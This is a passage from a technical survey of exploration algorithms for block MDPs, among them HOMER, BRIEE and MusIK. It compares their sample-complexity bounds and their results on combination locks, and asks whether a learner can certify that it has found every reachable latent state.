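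HOMER then trains a policy to reach each class. For class $i$ at level $h$, it gives an internal reward of 1 for arriving there and maximizes that reward with policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP). PSDP starts at level $h-1$ and works backwards. At each level, the agent uses a randomly chosen cover policy to get there, tries a random action and follows the policies already learned for the remaining steps. PSDP then picks the action that earns the most reward for each kind of observation. PSDP has to relearn the whole route for every class, because the best route to a distant state may begin with an action that is wrong for reaching any state at the next level.

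HOMER handles the diabolical lock, where PCID failed. Its $\phi^B$ merges the two good states at each level, as PCID does, but HOMER's policies act on the observation itself, so one policy per level is enough to reach both.

Misra and colleagues prove that HOMER finds a policy cover with $\alpha = 1/2$ in any block MDP, without requiring PCID's separability margin. The result requires that $N$ is large enough, the predictor class is rich enough, and the policy class contains the best response to every internal reward. The number of episodes grows as $1/\mu_{\min}^3$, so making the rarest state ten times rarer can multiply that number by a thousand.

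### Exploring by optimism

An optimistic algorithm acts as if the environment were the best one consistent with the data so far. Either this optimism is justified, or the agent learns where it was wrong. If no policy is likely to reach a state, errors about that state barely affect the value of any policy.

OLIVE, an algorithm by Jiang and colleagues, applies this idea to whole value functions. It keeps every candidate still consistent with the data, picks the one that predicts the most reward from the start, and runs the corresponding policy. If the agent earns the predicted reward, the policy is near-optimal, because the true value function is still among the candidates and predicts no more reward than the chosen one. Otherwise, OLIVE finds a level where the chosen candidate's predictions are inconsistent and discards every candidate that makes a similar error there. The low rank of the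 error matrix limits how many times OLIVE has to repeat this elimination.

OLIVE's search for the most optimistic candidate is computationally hard because, as Mhammedi and colleagues explain, the candidate has to satisfy non-convex constraints at all levels at once. Zhang and colleagues add that the constraints contain on-off conditions that gradient methods can't handle. Dann and colleagues proved in 2018 that OLIVE is intractable even when the states are visible.

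A more efficient approach is to learn a decoder and give the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried in a decoded state. Uehara and colleagues' algorithm Rep-UCB does this and needs a number of episodes that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible rate. But it requires a class of models that contains the true emission distributions. A robot with a camera, for example, would have to model wallpaper and shadows as well as which room it is in.

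Zhang and colleagues designed BRIEE to avoid modelling observations. In each round, the agent collects data at every level with its latest policy, BRIEE learns a new decoder for each level, and planning produces a policy that maximizes reward plus bonuses. For a decoded state $\hat s$ and action $a$ that the agent has tried $N(\hat s,a)$ times, the bonus is

$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\lambda + N(\hat s,a)}},\ 2\right\},$$

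where $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are parameters that BRIEE adjusts from round to round.

BRIEE trains its decoder to predict the averages of functions of the next observation, such as "is the first pixel black?". For any such function $f$, the average after $(x,a)$ depends only on $a$ and the latent state behind $x$, so the true decoder can predict it. A decoder that merges states with different dynamics will fail for some $f$. BRIEE therefore alternates between searching for an $f$ whose average the current decoder predicts badly and fitting a new decoder that predicts the averages of all the functions found so far.

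The data contain single values of $f(x')$ rather than averages, so a decoder's squared loss includes random variation in $f$ as well as the decoder's own error. Suppose a decoder merges $u$ and $v$ in the earlier example, and let $f$ be 1 for observations from $y$ and 0 for those from $z$. After action 1, the true averages are 0.9 from $u$ and 0.5 from $v$, but the merged decoder predicts 0.7 for both. Its squared error is 0.04, and the same is true for action 2. The random variation adds 0.17 for any decoder, which makes the total loss 0.21. An irrelevant pixel that is black half the time has a loss of 0.25 under every decoder, so a search for the largest loss would choose the pixel over $f$. BRIEE therefore subtracts the loss of the best decoder in the class, which leaves 0.04 for $f$ and 0 for the pixel.

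The contest uses a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the squared prediction error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ rounds, whereas the bound in ordinary regression shrinks like $1/n$. The final guarantee needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires 16 times as many episodes, compared with four times at a $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. But BRIEE needs neither a minimum reachability assumption nor a model of the observations, and gradient-based training can approximate its steps.

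### MusIK: which action led here?

Mhammedi and colleagues returned to level-by-level exploration and showed that it can work without minimum reachability after all. Their algorithm, MusIK, learns by multi-step inverse prediction: from the current observation and a later one, it predicts which action the agent took in between. (The name stands for "multi-step inverse kinematics".)

Learning to predict the action from two consecutive observations can leave some states unvisited. Misra and colleagues give an example in which the best one-step predictor merges two states, so a policy can reach the merged class every time without ever visiting one of the two. Lamb and colleagues showed in 2022 that using observations further apart fixes such problems when data are unlimited. Mhammedi and colleagues combined this idea with systematic exploration and proved that a finite number of episodes is enough.

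To build a policy cover for level $h$, MusIK works backwards from level $h-1$ to level 1. At each level $t$, it does the following:

1. The agent follows a random policy from the cover for level $t$, then takes a random action $a_t$.
2. It continues with one of the $S$ partial policies that MusIK has already learned for the remaining steps, again at random, until it sees $x_h$.
3. A model learns to predict both the action and the choice of partial policy from $x_t$ and $x_h$, using a decoder from $\Phi$.
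4. For each class of final observations, MusIK builds a longer partial policy that takes the most probable action and continues with the most probable partial policy.

Why should the most probable action be the best one? Fix the partial policy that the agent follows afterwards. Since the agent chose $a_t$ uniformly at random, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathbb{P}(a_t = a \mid s_t = s, s_h = s') = \frac{\mathbb{P}(s_h = s' \mid s_t = s, a_t = a)}{\sum_{a'} \mathbb{P}(s_h = s' \mid s_t = s, a_t = a')}.$$

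The denominator is the same for every action, so the action with the highest probability is the one most likely to lead to $s'$. In the running example, action 1 takes the agent from $u$ to $y$ with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.5. If the agent went from $u$ to $y$, the chance that it took action 1 is $0.9/1.4 \approx 0.64$. MusIK therefore learns to take action 1 in $u$ to reach $y$, without needing a reward for getting there.

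The decoders can number the latent states in any order, so the third partial policy at one step and the third class at the next may have different targets. Predicting the choice of partial policy shows which policies and classes share a target. The resulting policies have to remember which continuation they chose, but the memory they need grows only linearly with $H$.

### Giving up on rare states

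If MusIK ignores rare states at one level, the losses might still build up over later levels. Mhammedi and colleagues rule this out by adding an extra action to the environment in their proof, which sends the agent to a dead end and so ends the useful part of the episode. The learner never takes this action, but the policies it is compared with can.

Choose a small threshold $\varepsilon'$ and go through the levels in order. If none of the comparison policies reaches a state with probability at least $\varepsilon'$, all of them must quit there from then on. The later levels use these restricted policies. This has two consequences:

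- A comparison policy that quits in a rare state has no chance of reaching a later target from there, so the learner loses nothing by having no data on that state. Every other state has a reaching probability of at least $\varepsilon'$, so the argument for minimum reachability works with $\varepsilon'$ in place of $\mu_{\min}$.
- Quitting in one state removes at most $\varepsilon'$ from the probability of reaching any later target. There are $S$ states, so the total loss is at most $S\varepsilon'$.

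Mhammedi and colleagues set $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon/(2S)$, which limits the loss to $\varepsilon/2$. The best restricted policy therefore reaches any state with $\mu(s) \geq \varepsilon$ with at least half the maximum probability. MusIK reaches the state at least half as often as that policy, so it produces an $(\alpha,\varepsilon)$-policy cover with $\alpha = 1/4$. With 60 latent states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\varepsilon'$ is about 0.0008. If the best unrestricted policy reaches a state 10% of the time, the best restricted policy reaches it at least 5% of the time, and MusIK reaches it at least 2.5% of the time.

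The number of episodes grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and doesn't depend on $\mu_{\min}$. The user chooses $\varepsilon$ but may not know $\mu_{\min}$, which is a property of the environment. MusIK is not guaranteed to find states with $\mu(s)$ below $\varepsilon$, but the proof shows that missing them harms the search for other states only slightly.

### The lock comparisons

Experiments have tested all three algorithms on the diabolical lock with up to 100 levels. At 100 levels with ten actions, random play wins the main reward with probability $10^{-100}$, and a reward of 0.1 for falling into the trap can steer the agent away from the main reward. Memorizing a sequence of actions doesn't help, because the agent lands at random in one of two good states, which need different actions at about 90 of the 100 levels. The agent therefore has to recognize which state it is in. Each observation encodes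 the state and the level, with Gaussian noise and a fixed rotation that mixes the coordinates.

Misra and colleagues compared HOMER with two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, each with and without a bonus for unfamiliar observations. They gave each method up to 10 million episodes to reach half of the best possible value. Zhang and colleagues added LSVI-UCB, an optimistic method for problems with known features, and gave it random nonlinear features of the observations.

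| Method | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|
| PCID | none |
| A2C and PPO | 3 levels |
| LSVI-UCB with random features | 12 levels |
| A2C and PPO with a novelty bonus | 25 levels |
| HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK | 100 levels, the longest tried |

BRIEE needed fewer episodes than HOMER in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. They ran BRIEE with five random seeds but took HOMER's results from Misra and colleagues. The comparison probably favoured HOMER, because BRIEE had to find the optimal policy, whereas HOMER only had to reach half of that policy's value.

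MusIK did about as well as HOMER and BRIEE on short locks, and at 100 levels it needed just over a third as many episodes. Mhammedi and colleagues also ran five seeds, but they took the HOMER and BRIEE results from Zhang and colleagues. Those results covered only three of five seeds, which again helped the older methods. The comparison is also less exact because the locks differ slightly. For example, a wrong action in a good state always gives a reward of 0.1 in Mhammedi and colleagues' lock, but does so only half the time in the earlier ones.

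The rankings are plausible, but they provide little evidence about how the algorithms handle rare states. In this lock $\mu_{\min}$ is 1/2, so HOMER's assumption holds easily and there are no rare states for MusIK to leave uncovered. A good policy for one level of the lock can also be extended to the next, and the tested versions of HOMER and MusIK both use this to save episodes. A lock with a few nearly unreachable states would better test what BRIEE and MusIK add.

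Zhang and colleagues tested BRIEE on two variants with 30 levels. In the first, each observation determines only a probability distribution over latent states, so the environment is no longer a block MDP. BRIEE still matched a method that had the true features, although BRIEE's theorem doesn't cover this case. In the second, the agent earned a reward for every step into a good state, and BRIEE learned about twice as fast as with the original reward. HOMER can't benefit from these extra rewards because it explores before it uses the reward.

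### Work since 2024

More recent work has mostly changed the assumptions or the goal. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) describes an ideal dataset for a block MDP, built by picking a latent state and an action uniformly at random and then drawing an observation from that state. No policy can produce any observation-action pair more than $SA$ times as often as this dataset does, however many observations there are. This holds even for states that are hard to reach, but an agent may be unable to collect such data. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) adapts an earlier algorithm for deterministic transitions so that it needs only a regression oracle.

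The clustering algorithm in *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* needs no decoder class. With $n$ possible observations and $T$ time steps, its regret, the total reward the agent loses while learning, grows as $\sqrt{T} + n$. The best earlier bound was $\sqrt{T} + n^2$, and no algorithm can improve on the new dependence on $n$ and $T$ across the same class of problems. But this class is much narrower than PCID's or HOMER's. Every action must be able to lead from any latent state to any other, with probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor. Random actions therefore cover the whole environment, and locks are excluded because many of their transitions are impossible.

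*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends BRIEE's contest to problems with a safety constraint. The agent must maximize reward while keeping the expected total of a second signal, such as distance from obstacles, above a set level. The setting includes block MDPs, and the guarantee doesn't depend on $\mu_{\min}$. Over $K$ rounds, the bounds on the regret and on the total shortfall in the second signal both grow as $K^{3/4}$, so halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds.

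The shortfall is a weak measure of safety during learning, because a surplus in one round can cancel a violation in another. It also counts only one trajectory per round, although the agent runs $2H$ more to collect data for the decoder. With 20 levels, the shortfall leaves out 40 of every 41 trajectories. The experiments replace the contest with a simpler training objective that the theorem doesn't cover.

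## What replaces the number of observations in the bounds, and how large are they?

The bounds for PCID, HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK contain either $\log|\Phi|$ or the logarithm of the size of a class built from $\Phi$, instead of the number of possible observations. This helps more when the designer can choose a smaller class, though the other factors in the bounds often matter more.

### Where log|Φ| comes from

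Suppose a learner estimates the prediction error of one fixed decoder from $n$ independent samples, each with a loss between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is off by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. But the learner picks its decoder after looking at the data, so it needs accurate estimates for all the candidates at once. The chance that at least one estimate is off is no more than the sum of the individual chances. This is the union bound:

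$$\mathbb{P}(\text{some } \phi \in \Phi \text{ is off by more than } t) \le 2|\Phi|\,e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives

$$n = \frac{\log(2|\Phi|/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

With $t = \delta = 0.05$, the bound requires 738 samples for one decoder and 2,592 for the full set of 10,626 candidate decoders for the combination lock, which differ in which three positions they read. Doubling the number of candidates adds 139 samples, regardless of how many candidates there were before.

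The bounds don't depend on the number of observations, because each candidate decoder already assigns a state to every observation, including those the agent has never seen. This argument has to be repeated for each new dataset, however. MusIK, for example, fits a model for every pair of levels, which puts a factor of $H^2$ inside the logarithm.

Besides a decoder, MusIK's model has a table that gives, for each pair of decoded states, the probability of each action and partial policy. This table has $S^2 \times AS = AS^3$ entries, and $AS^3$ appears next to $\log|\Phi|$ in the bound.

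### How large log|Φ| is

Suppose the observations are colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, and there are ten latent states. A linear decoder scores each state with a weighted sum of the 12,288 colour values and picks the state with the highest score.

| Decoder class | Calculation | $\log\lvert\Phi\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decoders, 16-bit weights | $122{,}880 \times 16 \times \ln 2$ | 1.4 million |
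| Network with 10 million 16-bit weights | $10^7 \times 16 \times \ln 2$ | 110 million |
| All functions from images to states | $\lvert\mathcal{X}\rvert \times \ln 10$ | more than $10^{29{,}592}$ |

The number of observations reappears in the last row. The other two numbers are large but manageable, and moving from linear decoders to the network multiplies $\log|\Phi|$ by only about 80.

Counting bits overstates the difficulty, because two networks that differ in the last bit of one weight are almost the same decoder. A covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class to a chosen accuracy. Du et al. and Zhang et al. both note that its logarithm can replace $\log|\Phi|$.

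*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) reviews other measures from supervised learning. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of yes-or-no classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear decoders, a version for more than two labels is at most the number of weights, 122,880, whatever their precision. This is about 11 times smaller than the figure in the table, although bounds that use it have an extra logarithm. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels on the actual data, so it can be smaller still if the agent's images vary in only a few ways. None of these measures helps with the class of all functions, because that class can fit any labels.

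### The published bounds

Zhang et al. and Mhammedi et al. both compare the algorithms' bounds in a table. The version below evaluates the bounds for $S = 10$, $A = 4$, $H = 20$, $\log|\Phi| = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. $L$ is $\log|\Phi|$, and $U$ is the logarithm of the number of emission models that Rep-UCB considers. HOMER's bound also depends on the minimum reachability, set here to $\mu_{\min} = 0.1$.

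| Algorithm | Episodes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | $S^3A^2H^3L/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ |
| HOMER | $S^6AH(S^2A^3 + L)/\min(\varepsilon^2, \mu_{\min}^3)$ | $5.9 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Rep-UCB | $S^4A^2H^5(L + U)/\varepsilon^2$ | at least $5.1 \times 10^{18}$ |
| MusIK | $S^{10}A^2H^4(AS^3 + L)/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| BRIEE | $S^8A^{14}H^9L/\varepsilon^4$ | $1.4 \times 10^{39}$ |

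For environments with visible states, Jiang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the order of $SAH/\varepsilon^2$, which is 8 million episodes here. A simulator running a million episodes per second would take 8 seconds to run that many, 40 years to run the number in OLIVE's bound, and 40 billion years to run the number in MusIK's.

These values also assume a very small decoder class, since a log class size of 1,000 corresponds to only about ninety 16-bit weights. With the linear image decoders, OLIVE's value would be about 1,400 times larger. MusIK's would be only about 270 times larger, because the 4,000 entries in its table already contribute more than the 1,000.

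PCID's theorem holds only for sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't apply at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With $\mu_{\min} = 0.1$ and a separability margin of $\kappa = 1$, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about $8 \times 10^{-11}$. At that value, the theorem requires about $5 \times 10^{27}$ episodes, nearly all of them for estimating transitions. Using $\varepsilon = 0.01$ anyway would give $10^{17}$ episodes. The simplified version for deterministic transitions requires only about 32 million episodes for an exact policy cover, and then about 3.2 billion for a near-optimal policy.

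### Are the bounds comparable?

OLIVE's original bound is only roughly comparable with bounds that depend on the number of decoders, because it depends on the number of candidate value functions. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the bound by $SA$ to allow for value functions that assign a number to each decoded state and action. With $e^{1000}$ candidate value functions, the original bound would be about $3 \times 10^{13}$.

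HOMER's entry leaves out a term that depends on the policy class. In the full theorem of Misra and colleagues, this term is $S^5AH^4\log|\Pi|/\mu_{\min}^2$, where $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies for one step. If $\log|\Pi|$ is also 1,000, the full bound is about $7 \times 10^{15}$ episodes, and the missing term accounts for about 90% of it. This total is close to the table's value only by coincidence. At $\mu_{\min} = 0.5$, the table's formula gives about 20 times as many episodes as the theorem.

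MusIK's entry in Mhammedi and colleagues' table is the number of episodes needed to find a policy cover, although the table is supposed to compare the numbers needed to find a near-optimal policy. To get such a policy from the cover, they need a reachability threshold of $\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, which is 8,000 times smaller than $\varepsilon$. This raises the bound to about $8 \times 10^{31}$. Part of the increase comes from the reward scale, because their total reward can be as high as $H$, while the other papers cap it at 1. With the total reward capped at 1, MusIK would need about $2 \times 10^{29}$ episodes.

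The papers also count states differently. For OLIVE, PCID and BRIEE, $S$ is the number of states at one level. *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Uehara, Zhang and Sun, 2021) analyses Rep-UCB with a discount factor $\gamma$ instead of levels. This factor is between 0 and 1 and makes each later step count less. The comparison tables replace $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $H$.

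For HOMER and MusIK, $S$ is the total number of states over all levels. With 20 levels, $S$ must be at least 20, so $S = 10$ isn't possible. Ten states per level give $S = 200$, which raises HOMER's value to about $10^{26}$ and MusIK's to about $8 \times 10^{40}$. MusIK's bound is then worse than BRIEE's, at least at this accuracy. These values are probably too pessimistic, because both algorithms learn each level separately and their bounds could probably use the number of states at the largest level instead. But neither paper states its theorem that way.

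### Why the numbers are so large

The factor $S^{10}$ in MusIK's bound is a good example. The proof begins with the average error of the learned predictor, which shrinks like $\sqrt{(AS^3 + L)/n}$, and then goes through these steps:

- Converting the average error into the loss of one partial policy at one state multiplies it by up to $S^3A$.
- Adding up the losses over the states at a level contributes another $S$, and adding them up over levels contributes $H$.
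- The total must stay below the threshold for rare states, $\varepsilon/(2S)$, which contributes one more $S$.

The average error must therefore be at most about $\varepsilon/(S^5AH)$. Since it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the learner needs on the order of $S^{10}A^2H^2(AS^3 + L)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. MusIK repeats this for every pair of levels, which accounts for the other factor of $H^2$ in $H^4$.

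Each step of a proof has to hold in every block MDP, but few environments are likely to be bad for all the steps at once. Mhammedi and colleagues call their bound's dependence on $S$, $A$ and $H$ loose, and Misra and colleagues did not try to optimize the exponents in theirs.

Hidden states explain only part of the gap between the lower bound of 8 million episodes and MusIK's $10^{24}$. Mhammedi and colleagues also analyse a version of MusIK for visible states, where the learner has nothing to decode, and its bound is still about $10^{20}$ episodes. This is about 13 orders of magnitude above the lower bound, out of a total gap of 17.

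A better algorithm and analysis can also lower the bound by many orders of magnitude. Uehara and colleagues compare Rep-UCB with FLAMBE, an earlier algorithm that uses the same computational subroutines. If the rank of the transitions is $S$ and we leave out the size of the function classes, FLAMBE's bound is $A^9S^7/(\varepsilon^{10}(1-\gamma)^{22})$. With $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$ and the other values as before, this is about $10^{61}$, while Rep-UCB's bound is about $5 \times 10^{15}$.

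In experiments, the algorithms need far fewer episodes than their bounds require. On the stochastic lock with 20 levels, PCID's best setting used about 6,000 episodes. The theorem, with $\mu_{\min} = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 1.6$, requires at least $2.5 \times 10^{15}$.

BRIEE's bound is even further from the number of episodes needed in practice. On the diabolical lock with 100 levels and ten actions, linear decoders with 16-bit weights have $\log|\Phi|$ of about 4,300. Even with $\varepsilon = 1$, which any policy achieves when the total reward is at most 1, the formula gives about $3 \times 10^{39}$ episodes. BRIEE needed fewer episodes than HOMER, which solved this lock within a budget of 10 million.

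Some of this gap is due to the locks, which have no rare states and allow shortcuts. The experiments can't separate the effect of easy environments from that of loose proofs. Either way, a designer can't use the bounds to decide how many episodes to run, and ranking algorithms by their bounds is a poor guide to how they compare in practice. The bounds are most useful for qualitative information, such as whether they depend on $\mu_{\min}$.

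### Learning without a decoder class

If a designer knows nothing about the decoder, $\Phi$ must include every function on the $n$ possible observations. Jedra and colleagues point out that guarantees based on decoder classes are then no better than those for methods that ignore the blocks.

One approach treats the problem as clustering. An agent takes random actions, and the algorithm records how often each observation follows every other. It first groups the observations using a simplified version of these counts, then moves each observation to the group that best explains its transitions.

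Clustering can save a lot of data when the reward is known. The union bound multiplies the cost of finding the decoder by the cost of accuracy, which gives a term of order $n/\varepsilon^2$. Clustering roughly adds the two costs instead, and Jedra and colleagues' lower bound for this case is on the order of

$$n\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps of interaction, which their algorithm matches up to logarithmic factors as $n$ grows. With a million observations and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 4.6 million steps, compared with 10 billion without the blocks.

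They also prove a limit on how accurate the clustering can be. After $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the expected number of observations in the wrong group is at least about

$$n\,e^{-I\,TH/n}.$$

Here $TH/n$ is the average number of times each observation has appeared, and $I$ measures how differently the latent states behave. If $I = 1$ and each observation has appeared five times on average, at least about 0.7% of them are in the wrong group. Grouping every observation correctly takes about $n\ln n$ steps, or 14 million for a million observations. As with HOMER, an observation cannot be assigned to its latent state, even with unlimited data, if that state is kinematically inseparable from another.

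The theory assumes that the blocks have similar sizes, that every latent state can lead to every other, and that no observation is much more common than another in the same block. Camera images are unlikely to meet the last condition, and there are far too many possible images for exact recovery to be practical. Even ten-by-ten images in pure black and white would need about $9 \times 10^{31}$ steps at $I = 1$.

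The regret bound in *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* has the same limitation. The part that grows with $n$ is $n(S^3A + SH^3)$, or $84{,}000n$ in the running example, compared with $40n^2$ in the best earlier bound. The new bound is therefore smaller once there are more than about 2,100 observations. But the matching lower bound also grows with $n$, so without a decoder class, worst-case regret must depend on the number of observations.

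### When the true decoder is missing

All the guarantees with $\log|\Phi|$ assume realizability, meaning that $\Phi$ contains the true decoder. If it doesn't, more data can't reduce the error below that of the best decoder in $\Phi$. PCID's guaranteed probability of reaching a state falls by $2H\epsilon_f$, where $H$ is the number of levels and $\epsilon_f$ is the fraction of each state's observations that the decoder misreads. With 20 levels, an error of 1% lowers this probability by 0.4, and an error of 2.5% leaves no guarantee.

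The learner may not even find a decoder that is this good on every state, because least squares picks the candidate with the lowest average error on the data. If 1% of the data comes from one state, a decoder with an average error of 1% may be wrong on every observation from that state, which may be the only way to reach the later levels.

In supervised learning, it is much less of a problem if the class doesn't contain the true function. With enough data, the candidate with the fewest mistakes is close to the best in the class, whatever the data look like. Li shows that reinforcement learning has no similar guarantee in general, even when the learner only has to compete with the best policy in a given class. Li constructs a block MDP with only two latent states per level in which every algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in $H$, even with a simulator that it can reset.

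Learning can take exponentially many episodes even when the policy class contains the optimal policy and $\Phi$ contains the true decoder. This happens in the lock from *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* because $\Phi$ is so large.

These lower bounds apply to particular policy classes, so they don't prove that learning fails whenever the decoders are slightly wrong. Jiang and colleagues have a more encouraging result for OLIVE, which needs a suitable candidate value function rather than the true decoder. Under the policies that OLIVE might run, the function's prediction at each level must equal, on average, the reward plus its prediction at the next level. If this holds only approximately, OLIVE's guarantee weakens gradually.

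## Can a learner know that it has found every reachable latent state?

A learner's list of latent states can be incomplete because the agent never visited a state, or because the decoder mistook a state for another one even though the agent visited it many times. PCID made the second error on the diabolical combination lock, where it merged the two good states at each level.

A learner cannot be certain that it has found every reachable latent state, because a state the agent has never visited leaves no evidence in the data. It can only infer that the agent would probably have visited every reachable state by now. By contrast, a learner can look for harmful mergers in data it already has, because when a decoder merges two states with different futures, what happens next depends on more than the decoded state and the action.

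Both problems disappear when a program can read the state directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents a benchmark of interactive games for AI agents, describes a tool that identifies each game state by a hash. The tool lists the valid actions in every state it visits, tries them, and merges paths that arrive at the same hash. It also records whether it has explored the whole reachable graph. If each action always has the same result in a given state, a fully explored graph proves that no reachable state is missing, because no action leads from a listed state to an unlisted one. A learner in a block MDP has no such identifier, and its actions may have random results.

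### How many episodes it takes to rule out a state

Suppose the best policy reaches a state $z$ with probability $p$. Whatever the agent does, each episode misses $z$ with probability at least $1-p$, so $n$ episodes all miss it with probability at least $(1-p)^n$. To bring this below $\delta$, the agent needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

episodes. At 95% confidence, this is about $3/p$. Ruling out a state with $p = 0.0001$ therefore takes about 30,000 episodes, and ruling out a one-in-a-million state takes about 3 million.

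A cleverer analysis of the data can't reduce this number. Suppose $z$ can be reached only through a single transition that occurs with probability $p$, and compare this environment with one that has no $z$ but is otherwise the same. A useful learner should declare its list of states complete in the second environment, say with probability 0.95 after $n$ episodes. The two environments look the same until the agent visits $z$, so in the first one the learner wrongly declares its list complete with probability at least $0.95(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.0001$ and 10,000 episodes, that is 35%.

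The 30,000 episodes are also a best case, because they assume that the agent always uses the best policy for reaching $z$. A learner that doesn't know about $z$ has to try every combination of state and action. Most levels of the 20-level lock have 12 combinations, and an episode can try only one per level. If any of the 12 might lead to a hidden state once in 10,000 tries, checking them all takes at least 360,000 episodes, even with perfect policies for reaching the known states.

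*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) proves a related result for visible states. No learner or verifier can certify from samples alone that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1 if the number of samples depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and $\delta$. In the paper's three-state example, the agent can get stuck for a long time in a state whose only exit to the target is a very rare transition. Until that transition occurs, the data look the same as if there were no exit.

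This obstacle disappears if the agent is given $p_{\min}$, a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. In the stochastic lock, $p_{\min} = 0.1$, so an action has at most ten possible results in each state, and the 60 states and four actions give at most 2,400 transitions. If the agent tries every action 103 times in every state, it will see every transition with probability at least 95%.

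Akshay and colleagues call this assumption mild, and it is standard in their field. It is reasonable for a game with dice but much less so for a robot. Nobody can determine $p_{\min}$ from the data, because the data may not contain the rarest transition. Someone looking for a one-in-10,000 accident would rule it out by assuming that $p_{\min} = 0.1$.

### Searching one level at a time

There are $4^{20}$ possible action sequences, and random play reaches a given good state at level 20 of the lock only about once in a million episodes. Ruling out that state at 95% confidence therefore takes about 3.1 million random episodes, although one episode with the right policy would be enough.

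A complete cover of one level makes the next level much easier to search. Suppose a cover has $N$ policies and reaches every state at level $h$ at least $\alpha$ times as often as possible. Every route to a state $s'$ at the next level goes through some state at level $h$ and some action there. An agent that follows a randomly chosen cover policy and then takes a random action therefore reaches $s'$ with probability at least

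$$\frac{\alpha}{NA}\,\mu(s').$$

In the deterministic lock, $N = 3$, $A = 4$ and $\alpha = 1$, so this is at least one in 12. It is actually one in six for a good state, because each good state has two entrances. With 37 episodes per level, or about 700 in all, the agent visits every reachable state in the lock with 95% confidence. (Learning to recognize the states takes more data.)

As with PCID and HOMER, this works only if the cover of level $h$ is complete. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), which deals with environments where several agents act at once, instead uses a planning model that gives the agent a reward and sends it to a final state as soon as it reaches any state-action pair that still needs data. A policy's value in this model is therefore its probability of reaching such a pair.

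The analysis assumes that this probability is at least a constant $p_{\text{reach}}$ as long as any such pair remains. By the earlier arithmetic, the learner then needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/p_{\text{reach}}$ trajectories to find one. If it finds none, it can stop searching, provided the assumed value of $p_{\text{reach}}$ is correct. Like $\mu_{\min}$, $p_{\text{reach}}$ is a property of the environment that the learner can't confirm by exploring.

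### What a policy cover certifies

MusIK's theorem doesn't need such a constant. It guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the output contains a good policy for every state with $\mu(s) \geq \varepsilon$, where $\mu(s)$ is the maximum probability of reaching $s$ under any policy. When this guarantee holds, the output policies miss only states that every policy, including those the agent never tried, reaches with probability below $\varepsilon$.

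The probability $1-\delta$ applies to the whole run. If 100 learners ran MusIK independently with $\delta = 0.05$, about five could end up with a cover that misses an easily reachable state, and the theorem gives no way to identify them.

The probabilities of reaching omitted states also add up. If the cover omits $k$ states, a policy enters one of them with probability at most $k\varepsilon$, which is at most $S\varepsilon$. With 60 states and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this upper bound is 6%. Reducing it to 0.01% requires an $\varepsilon$ of about $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$. MusIK's bound on the number of episodes grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the guarantee then requires 360,000 times as many episodes.

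The location of the omitted states determines how pessimistic $S\varepsilon$ is. If one action can lead to 50 of them, each with a probability just below $\varepsilon$, the probability of reaching at least one is almost $50\varepsilon$. If the 50 states lie one behind another, the agent has to enter the first to reach the rest, so the probability of reaching at least one is below $\varepsilon$.

The certificate is of little use without a limit on the number of states. Suppose an action leads to one of 2,000 states at random, each with probability 0.0005. Each state's probability is below a threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, but a policy that takes this action enters one of these states in every episode.

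The $1/\varepsilon^2$ in MusIK's bound is much worse than the $1/p$ needed to rule out a single state. When states are visible, the $1/\varepsilon^2$ growth in the number of episodes comes from estimating the transitions, not from finding the states. The bound of Jin and colleagues has a term $S^4AH^7/\varepsilon$ for finding a cover and a term $S^2AH^5/\varepsilon^2$ for estimating the transitions.

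### What the learner has to take on trust

The certificate also depends on assumptions that the run doesn't test, starting with the number of states. MusIK's decoders have only $S$ possible outputs, so a decoder with 50 outputs has to merge some states if there are really 60. PCID's theorem assumes at most $M$ states per level. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) develops a version of HOMER that doesn't need minimum reachability, but the user still has to supply $S$.

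Realizability is hard to check because the learner doesn't know how low the prediction error could be. PCID predicts the previous state and action, which even the true decoder can't predict perfectly. A large remaining error may be due to chance, or it may mean that $\Phi$ doesn't contain the true decoder.

A learner can partly test decodability by checking whether earlier observations help predict what happens next when it already has the current one. In a block MDP they don't, so if they help, the environment is not a block MDP over these observations. Finding that they don't help is inconclusive, because the predictor may have been too weak to use them.

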